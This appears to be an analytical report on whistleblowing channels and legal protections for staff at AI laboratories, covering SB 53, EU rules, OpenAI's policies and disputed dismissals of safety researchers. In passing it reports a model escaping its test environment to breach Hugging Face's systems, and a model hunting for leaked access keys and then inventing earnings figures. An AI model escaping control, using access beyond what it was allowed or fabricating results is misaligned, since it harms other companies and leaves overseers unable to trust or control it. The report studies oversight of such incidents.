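Pilots can report to NASA because it has no power over their licences or jobs. An AI laboratory can offer some of this independence by hiring an outside company to take reports, but the reports then go back to the employer. American AI laboratories have no counterpart to NASA that collects hazard reports from each one and warns the others. Such a body would find it harder than NASA does to hide who had reported, because thousands of pilots use the same airports, while only six people may have worked on a particular safety test. It would also have to remove trade secrets from the reports, or the laboratories would refuse to let staff take part.

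Aviation's limited immunity would not transfer easily to AI laboratories either. Pilots value it because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, so the laboratory would have to offer the protection itself. It could promise not to discipline anyone who, within ten days, reports an honest mistake such as accidentally switching off a monitoring system. Deliberate concealment would remain punishable, as it is in aviation.

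A laboratory's own managers mostly determine whether staff can see that problems get corrected. NASA publishes what pilots tell it, so even a pilot who has never reported anything can see that reports are useful. A laboratory may have good reasons to keep a weakness in its model secret from the public, but it can usually tell its staff that a colleague found one and engineers have fixed it.

The largest gap is in inspection. California requires the biggest AI developers to have an internal channel, but no American regulator routinely visits their laboratories to ask employees whether they are afraid to use it, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. Without waiting for a regulator, a laboratory's board could hire an outside organisation to ask staff Millstone's four questions every year and publish the answers.

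## The channels AI laboratories offer and the laws behind them

Suppose a researcher at an AI laboratory tests whether a new model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and the model does well enough to alarm her. Her managers have seen the same results, but they think the safeguards will hold and plan to release the model next month. Unlike the brake engineer, who could point to a false test record, she has only her technical judgment, which her managers don't share.

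### A danger that may break no law

American whistleblower laws mostly protect private-sector employees only when they report lawbreaking. Releasing a dangerous model may be legal, so an employee who warns about one may not be protected. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that a federal law protects government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but does not cover private employees. New York protects private employees who give such warnings, and a risk of significant harm to one person is enough, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. California, where most of the large American laboratories have their headquarters, protected only reports of illegality until it passed SB 53.

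During a cybersecurity test in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency.

The researcher's evidence is also harder to use than an accountant's. An invoice for goods that never arrived means much the same to any investigator, but the meaning of a model's test score depends on how hard the testers tried to get dangerous answers out of it and which safeguards were running. A government office without AI specialists may be unable to tell whether the researcher or her manager is right.

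Her evidence is probably confidential too. When OpenAI (2026) announced its current policy on raising concerns, it stressed that confidentiality agreements still bar present and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. An employee who wrongly thinks the law protects her report could therefore lose her retaliation claim and also face a claim for breach of contract.

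### Who can report what under SB 53

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, partly fills this gap. *California SB 53 September 2025*, the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Larger training runs and rising revenue can add companies to both groups.

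A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee", or use a contract to silence one, for reporting either of the following:

- that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk
- that it has broken the transparency rules in the same law

SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law therefore protects internal reports, which the Dodd-Frank Act does not, but its list of recipients does not include journalists.

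Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include someone stealing a model and causing harm with it. A researcher who tests for biological risks almost certainly qualifies, but the Institute for Law & AI finds the definition unclear beyond such cases. It could include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. Late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Contractors don't qualify, although laboratories often hire them to look for dangerous weaknesses in models.

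A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
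- escaping the control of its developer or user

The threshold depends on how large a single incident could be, so 200 deaths in 200 separate incidents would not count. It can also exclude the flaw with the higher expected number of deaths. Suppose one flaw has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to 1,000 deaths and another is almost certain to cause 40. The expected number of deaths is 10 for the first and about 40 for the second. An employee could report the first as a catastrophic risk if a 1 per cent chance is "material", a word SB 53 does not define, but she could not report the second as one.

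The Hugging Face breach was the right kind of event, because a model escaped its controls and attacked another company's systems. But OpenAI's account refers to limited private data, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). An employee who had predicted that breach would probably not have met the threshold, unless she had good reason to think something much worse could happen.

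The transparency rules may prove more useful to employees. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. If the framework calls for two weeks of biological testing and the company stops after three days, the company has broken the law. Any employee can report this under California's general whistleblower law without having to estimate how many people might die. Employees can also report a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

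However, each company writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Once a company has withdrawn a promise, an employee can't report it for breaking that promise.

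The table shows when California law would protect someone who reports a large frontier developer to the attorney general, assuming they have reasonable cause.

| What the person reports | Safety tester | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could help someone kill hundreds of people, but the company has broken no rule | Protected | Probably not | Probably not |
| The company skipped a test that its framework requires | Protected | Protected | Probably not |
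| The model could seriously injure 40 people, but the company has broken no rule | No | No | No |

A contractor who works full-time for one laboratory might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

### The anonymous channel and the $10,000 fine

A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting these dangers and breaches anonymously. Each month, it must tell the reporter how the investigation stands and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

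This gives directors far more than the annual report that British banks must give their boards. The law requires the company to share the reports themselves, so a line reading "model safety: 1, closed" should not be enough. But officers, who are senior executives, also receive the reports, so the executive in charge of the release may be able to guess who complained. He loses access only if the report accuses him of wrongdoing, and the researcher may think he has just made a bad decision.

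The Institute for Law & AI also found that an employee may use SB 53's anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion has therefore used the channel correctly, but may have no claim under SB 53 if her employer identifies and dismisses her.

An employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether allowing it would frighten other employees.

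The official penalties are much weaker. A large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, but only up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 in less than eleven minutes. Damages from a lawsuit are a more serious deterrent, if the employee can afford to sue. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyer's fees.

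The attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene over a dangerous model whose developer has broken no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. An employee who stays silent because she expects nobody to act would gain little from SB 53's protection.

### Europe's reporting tool and the bill in Congress

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Failing to deal with a serious danger can therefore break the law, so European employees depend less on a special rule for lawful but dangerous conduct. The EU AI Office, which enforces these duties, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025 that lets people submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

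Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Before then, people who used the AI Office's reporting tool were protected only if the breach also fell within a field the rules already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The rules also cover contractors, job applicants and former employees. An employee in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but the EU rules would probably do little to protect her against an employer in California.

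The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither proposal had become law by 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues published their article.

Grassley's bill would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. The amendment also covers contractors. These rules would protect most of the people in the table above who lack protection.

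One objection is that such a broad standard could protect employees who raise vague or mistaken alarms. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the standard for decades and that an employee would still need a reasonable belief. Koch, one of the three, leads AIWI, the non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, so their support for the bill is advocacy. But readers can easily check their account of what the bill covers against its text.

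### How OpenAI handles two kinds of concern

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took its present form in January, covers employees, interns and contractors. It distinguishes misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or a breach of company rules, from "AI safety concerns", meaning any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The researcher's worry about the virus test qualifies even if nobody has broken a rule and the possible harm falls well below California's threshold.

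OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because judging them takes a lot of background knowledge. An employee who is uncomfortable doing so can go to the Compliance team at any time or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. The line has been open around the clock since April 2024 and accepts anonymous reports by voice or in writing. OpenAI states that it cannot use the line's metadata to identify a reporter, and Compliance can use the line to send the reporter questions.

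What happens next depends on which kind of concern it is.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for two business days | No deadline |
| Update | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | When the review ends, with no deadline |
| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Formal investigation | Yes, for credible allegations | No |
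| Question to settle | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Where it may go | The board's audit committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The two deadlines appear only in the procedure for misconduct. An employee with a safety concern can't rely on them, although California's requirement for monthly updates would still apply if she is a covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53.

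As in the brake pad dispute, there may be no culprit for a formal investigation to find. A sensible start is to ask whether the decision-makers had enough information. For example, the executive who approved the release may never have seen the virus results.

Compliance may close the matter once it finds that the appropriate people took part in the decision, but those people may be the researcher's own managers, and they can decide badly even with all the information. OpenAI does not promise that anyone independent of the launch will examine the evidence, or that it will record her objection and reopen the question if new results support her.

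Some cases could fall under either procedure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models. OpenAI lists failure to comply with the framework as an AI safety concern, but it counts intentional violations of AI safety policy, and any breach of AI safety law, as misconduct. If a team forgets a test that the framework requires, the lack of intent suggests a review without a formal investigation. But if OpenAI uses the framework to comply with SB 53, leaving out the test may also be illegal, which suggests an investigation. An employee who reports the omission could mention both possibilities and ask Compliance which procedure it will follow.

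### What AIWI found in the policy

AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 organisations and individuals have signed its call. AIWI reviewed OpenAI's earlier policy with outside experts, including an academic who led the work on ISO's whistleblowing standard, and sent the company 13 recommendations. In its preliminary assessment of the 2026 version, AIWI found that OpenAI had wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun revising the policy before it received the recommendations, so the assessment does not show how much of the change the campaign caused.

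The score of eight out of 13 counts both full and partial improvements. The separate category for safety concerns is a clear gain. Giving Compliance the central role only partly answers AIWI's objection that the legal department had too much influence, because OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from the lawyers or senior executives.

AIWI also found no way for a reporter to appeal against an outcome or take the matter directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Outside the EU, OpenAI does not promise to ask for a reporter's consent before sharing information that could identify her, so an employee in San Francisco has a weaker written promise of confidentiality than a colleague in Dublin. OpenAI does not make clear whether employees could enforce its ban on retaliation in court, which matters more after the company's disputed dismissals in 2026.

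AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with SB 53 and noted that the policy does not mention monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or an annual notice of employees' rights. But SB 53 requires companies to take these steps without requiring a policy that describes them, and a company can display a permanent notice instead of sending an annual one. AIWI also expected a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, whereas the law requires only that accused officers or directors not receive the quarterly information about the complaint against them. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may already do what its policy leaves out. Including this information in the policy would still help employees who are deciding whether to report.

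OpenAI seems to go further than California law in one respect. It opens its anonymous line to all staff, while the law requires one only for covered employees.

### Reporting a model instead of a colleague

In September 2026 OpenAI added a process for cases in which a model itself misbehaves. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, meaning model behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. In one of the six examples OpenAI published with the framework, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, then invented earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.

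Any employee can flag a suspected case, according to Fried and Sabin. The safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks.

| Track | When OpenAI says it will disclose the case |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, with no fixed limit |

The third track is mainly for complex cases that involve other companies. On any track, security and legal duties can delay the release of details, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice while it is still investigating. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can take it to senior leadership if colleagues disagree.

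This process resembles NASA's reporting system for pilots more than a whistleblowing hotline. An employee who flags odd behaviour by a model does not have to accuse anyone, so she may have less to fear. She can also see whether her report led to anything, because OpenAI has promised to publish the results. Publication also lets other laboratories check their own models for the same fault.

Unlike NASA, OpenAI is judging its own product. The reviewers work for the company whose reputation a disclosure could damage, and appeals go no higher than its senior leaders. Outsiders will not see the cases that OpenAI decides to leave out. OpenAI could make the process easier to judge by also publishing how many cases staff flagged and how many it disclosed. If staff flagged 60 cases and OpenAI published six, the other 54 might be trivial, but outsiders would at least know to ask about them.

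The process also covers only what models do, so a researcher who thinks managers have cut testing too short still has to go to the Integrity Line or an outside authority.

### What the other laboratories have made public

Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy explains how people working for the company can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing risks from more capable models. This would suit a researcher who believes the company skipped a required test, but it is less clearly useful to one who thinks the framework requires too little testing. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists channels for outsiders, including one that pays people who find ways around its models' safeguards.

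Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI. A 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute describes what they had made public. Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation against employees and contractors. Meta's code links to a reporting line and refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that outsiders could not obtain. xAI stated that its employees could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, and gave the Institute further details in a survey.

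In 2025, the Future of Life Institute also scored each company's whistleblowing arrangements from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. The first three rows of the table use those scores. The Institute did not score board reporting or published figures, so the last two rows rely on the companies' policies and AIWI's assessment.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside recipient for reports | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
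| Anonymous reporting with two-way messages | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Route past executives | 5 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Board reporting | Some serious cases | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Published usage figures | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |

No laboratory scores well in every row. Google DeepMind has the best route for reports to bypass executives but no outside recipient, while OpenAI and Meta have outside recipients but weaker routes around executives. A zero may also mean that a company gave the Institute no evidence, since the scores depend on public documents and survey answers. Any large frontier developer must now share reports with its directors every quarter, regardless of its own policy.

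The overall scores were 4.9 for Google DeepMind, 4.8 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Anthropic, 2.2 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. The differences among the top three are too small to matter. All three scored well on access to channels and poorly on what happens after a report arrives. The Institute gave every company it assessed, including three Chinese ones, zero on eight of the 29 criteria. The eight included a right of appeal, checks for retaliation during the year after a case, staff training and independent audits of the channel.

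Some of the scores are out of date. OpenAI scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, but it now aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days. The Institute also assessed Anthropic before the company published its partial policy.

The newer *AI Safety Index*, with evidence up to June 2026, grades Anthropic B, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C−, Meta D+ and xAI F for governance and accountability. Three of the four indicators behind each grade concern whistleblowing, including one on how the company has treated people who speak up, which a written policy can't show. The fourth concerns the company's structure. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's policy reasonable in quality, but concluded that Meta had undermined it by suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company).

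None of these grades shows whether employees use the channels. From 2027, California's attorney general must give the legislature anonymised totals each year of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The totals will leave out concerns that staff raise only inside their companies, so a low total, like a quiet hotline, won't show that staff have few concerns. A laboratory could help outsiders interpret the totals by publishing how many safety concerns its staff raised in a year, how many led to a change and how many of the staff who raised them later complained of retaliation.

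## What happened when AI laboratory staff raised concerns

AI laboratories don't publish figures on how staff use their speak-up channels, so outsiders learn about concerns mostly from public disputes. One such dispute, in 2024, was about what OpenAI's employees could say after they left.

### A promise of silence worth $2 million

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Sayidali and colleagues recount that he refused, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity, a stake in the company he had already earned. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promises.

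These events are not seriously disputed, but it is not known how many people signed OpenAI's terms and then kept quiet about a danger. Retaliation usually threatens an employee's future pay, which she may be able to replace by finding another job, but these terms threatened money that people had already earned. Someone who had worked at the company longer, and probably knew more, therefore had more to lose by speaking.

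In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline. In July 2024 Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute.

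| What the letter asked of companies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay | OpenAI and Anthropic gave up such terms in 2024, and Google has begun to remove a ban on criticism from new contracts |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI has an anonymous line, but its own Compliance team manages it |
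| Let staff raise risks openly, including in public, if they protect trade secrets | Some researchers do criticise their employers in public, but others say that dismissals have made staff afraid |
| Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No laboratory is known to have agreed, and OpenAI's policy still forbids revealing trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure |

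### The executive who objected to a launch

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, say almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

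The timing is suspicious, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI dismissed her for objecting, because objecting to launches is part of a safety executive's job. If she objected once every two months on average, at random times, there would be a 37 per cent chance that she had objected to something in the four weeks before her dismissal, even if the reason for it was unrelated. It would help to know when the discrimination complaint arrived, who investigated it, and what happened to other executives who faced similar complaints.

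California's SB 53 would probably not have protected her for raising her concerns, because it covers only catastrophic risks. The state's general whistleblower law might have protected her if she reasonably believed the launch was illegal.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Some months later, in July 2026, a model under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times.

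If the account is right, the employees easily reached people with the power to act. An anonymous hotline or a more independent recipient might have added pressure, but the executives already had the information and chose to move quickly. Before the door plug blew off, Boeing similarly knew its instruction on removing parts was a problem.

In October OpenAI announced that it had replayed the incident through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests but does not prove that heeding the warning could have prevented the breach, because engineers who build a monitor after a breach know what to look for. The monitors OpenAI could have built in the spring might have missed it.

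### Three safety researchers dismissed

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

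OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found they violated clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

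The researchers deny wrongdoing in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The table combines the letter with each researcher's separate statements. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that these were its reasons.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing |
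| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | His work on an agreement between companies required it. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

They also deny leaking to The Information for an article about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They have heard rumours that they shared a memo meant for the board, but say OpenAI never raised this with them.

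According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly dismissed them after checking their personal phones. It found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also to protect their privacy, and the setting deletes the record that could show which explanation is right. Staff whose job includes discussing sensitive work with outsiders would be safer using a system that both organisations can check later.

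The public still doesn't know what information the three shared, who received it, whether it caused harm, or whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct by others. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule, punished people for working closely with its auditors, or did some of each.

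OpenAI describes its policies as clear, while the researchers say that it was developing them during the investigation. OpenAI could settle this part of the dispute without revealing any secrets by publishing its rules on outside contacts as they stood in August.

### Whether staff should be free to talk to outside evaluators

The law would probably not have protected the researchers even if they had warned a private group about a serious danger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, explains that existing law generally protects Californians who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He doubts that it should protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. An employee who had also raised the danger internally might have a claim based on that internal report.

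There are good reasons for such a limit. A regulator has legal duties of secrecy and powers to act on what it learns, while a private research group may have neither. The group may also have weaker computer security than the laboratory, and a description of how a laboratory monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring. If 300 employees could each decide which outsiders to trust, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of choosing badly, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

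The argument against the limit is that evaluators need candid contacts inside the company. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face breach. With so little time, evaluators depend on someone who can tell them which logs are worth reading and which official explanation engineers doubt. A contact who fears dismissal will answer only the question asked. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written by AIWI's leader and two co-authors, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. It also notes that OpenAI disclosed the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it.

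Koch and his co-authors are advocates, and they can't know whether the three shared only what OpenAI had promised to share. But they are right that an audit is worth much less if the company chooses everything the auditor hears.

A laboratory could protect its secrets and still let evaluators speak freely with staff by binding the evaluators to secrecy, listing the few subjects that need approval, and allowing them to interview any employee without a manager present. Korbak and colleagues ask for part of this, urging OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A laboratory could also copy Millstone and have a separate panel review any proposed dismissal of someone who has raised a concern.

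### What members of Congress asked OpenAI

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the dismissals outrageous and promised to demand answers. In August he had already led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures, and in September he complained that neither company had been open enough, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Representative Casar, 2026).

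On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, including Casar, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight is in place.

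The first of these requests goes too far if it covers any safety information sent to anyone, since that could include instructions for getting round a model's safeguards. The factual questions are more useful, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't force a company to answer. California's attorney general, who has more power, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around 1 October as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The inquiry could extend to the earlier warnings about monitoring if he asks for them.

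### DeepMind staff ask to speak after they leave

By November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind were asking the company to remove a contract term that forbids them from criticising it, even after they leave, so that they could discuss the risks of AI publicly. Google replied that it did not plan to enforce the term against former employees and had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. It had begun leaving the term out of new contracts but had not changed existing ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on a Washington Post report.

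A contract term that a company never enforces can still silence people. A former researcher who wants to publish a warning has to consider that Google might change its mind, and even a small chance of being sued by one of the world's richest companies is frightening. If Google does not intend to enforce the term, it could easily release everyone from it in writing.

Days later, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credited Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, with helping to force a reversal on gagging former staff. Liguori mainly objected to Google's cloud-computing contract with Israel, so she was disputing what the company should do rather than reporting a broken rule.

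Some DeepMind staff are trying collective bargaining. Those in London will soon vote on a union that would represent 1,200 people, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The organisers want a right to refuse certain work on ethical grounds, such as technology that could help a military automate killing. A union can also raise a concern without revealing which member noticed the problem, which would be valuable in a small team.

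### Leaving for an outside evaluator

Other employees resign, as some at OpenAI and Anthropic have done in recent months over how their employers handle AI's dangers. A few researchers have gone on to test models from outside, including Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. People also move in the other direction. Balesni helped found the evaluator Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI.

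Someone who leaves a laboratory for an outside evaluator knows which questions to ask, and the laboratory can no longer fire her. But she loses access to its internal discussions, still has to keep its secrets, and may need its permission to test its next model. Because of these moves, many laboratory staff also have former colleagues at outside evaluators. Clear rules about what they may discuss with each other would protect both the staff and the laboratory.

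### What is known about use

Without usage figures, the next best evidence would be a survey of whether a representative sample of laboratory staff know about and trust their speak-up channels. No such survey appears to have been published.

The nearest substitute is a set of interviews in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025). Many current and former insiders told AIWI they did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected using an official channel to bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

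AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually worried. The interviews show that some employees distrust the channels, but not how many. AIWI also had a reasonable impression of at least one company. A laboratory can easily relieve the first person's discomfort by explaining the procedure to everyone, so that nobody has to ask.

Staff have also spoken up by petition. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed one called Pacing the Frontier. People who would sign a petition alongside hundreds of colleagues may not be willing to report a problem alone, so this figure doesn't show how many would use a hotline.

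### Why successful warnings stay out of sight

Like the banking scandals, these public disputes can't show how often internal reports succeed. Suppose a researcher persuades her managers to test a model for another week, and engineers find and fix a fault. The public would notice at most a slightly later release, and the laboratory may not count her concern as a report because she raised it in an ordinary discussion about a launch.

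Many failures are just as hard to see, because if managers reject a sound warning and no accident follows, neither side has much reason to publicise it. The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI became news only after the related breach.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that staff have no concerns. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no newly reported whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic since that summer. OpenAI dismissed its safety executive shortly afterwards. Her concerns, and perhaps others, may already have been circulating inside the company during that period.

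An outside auditor could fill some of this gap. In September 2026, OpenAI and other companies each promised the White House that they would work with one. An auditor could pick 30 safety disagreements from meeting notes and launch reviews, including ones that nobody reported formally, and check what the company did about each. It could also interview the people who objected, without giving their names to managers.

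### Equity, small teams and the mission

An employee of an AI laboratory may weigh the choice to report differently from the brake engineer, partly because she may own shares in the company. Suppose she will receive $2 million of shares in equal parts over the next four years and would lose any unvested shares if the company dismissed her. If she thinks that reporting carries a 10 per cent risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $200,000 now and $150,000 in a year, when $1.5 million is still to come. Waiting a year reduces her expected loss by $50,000, but the model she is worried about may come out next month.

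Her colleagues have money at stake too. If her report delayed a launch and lowered the company's value by 1 per cent, 500 people with $2 million each in equity would lose $10 million in total. Most of them would probably never retaliate, but she might reasonably expect some to be unfriendly.

Wealth can also make people more willing to speak up. Some of the most sought-after researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, often with favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom to speak publicly, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), summarising an Axios report. A company will hesitate to dismiss someone a competitor would hire the same day. Such people are a small minority, so their outspokenness isn't evidence that a junior tester feels safe.

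A small team makes it easier to identify who raised a concern. The field is also small, so a researcher's next manager may be a friend of her current one. But in a team of six, she can often talk directly to the person who makes the decision and may never need a formal channel.

Loyalty to the company's mission can lead people to raise concerns or to keep quiet. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was much more than a job for them, and even after their dismissal they urged former colleagues to hold it to its mission. Someone who believes that her employer is building a dangerous technology for good reasons has a strong motive to warn it. But she may also think that she can prevent more harm by staying than by making one report. If she expects to catch three more serious faults over the next two years, dismissal would take away her chance to catch them as well as her pay.

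An employee at an AI laboratory may also keep quiet because she fears bad publicity would help a less careful competitor. A promise to protect her job does not address that fear. A confidential route to a regulator or an independent expert might, because she could get help with the danger without damaging the company's public reputation.
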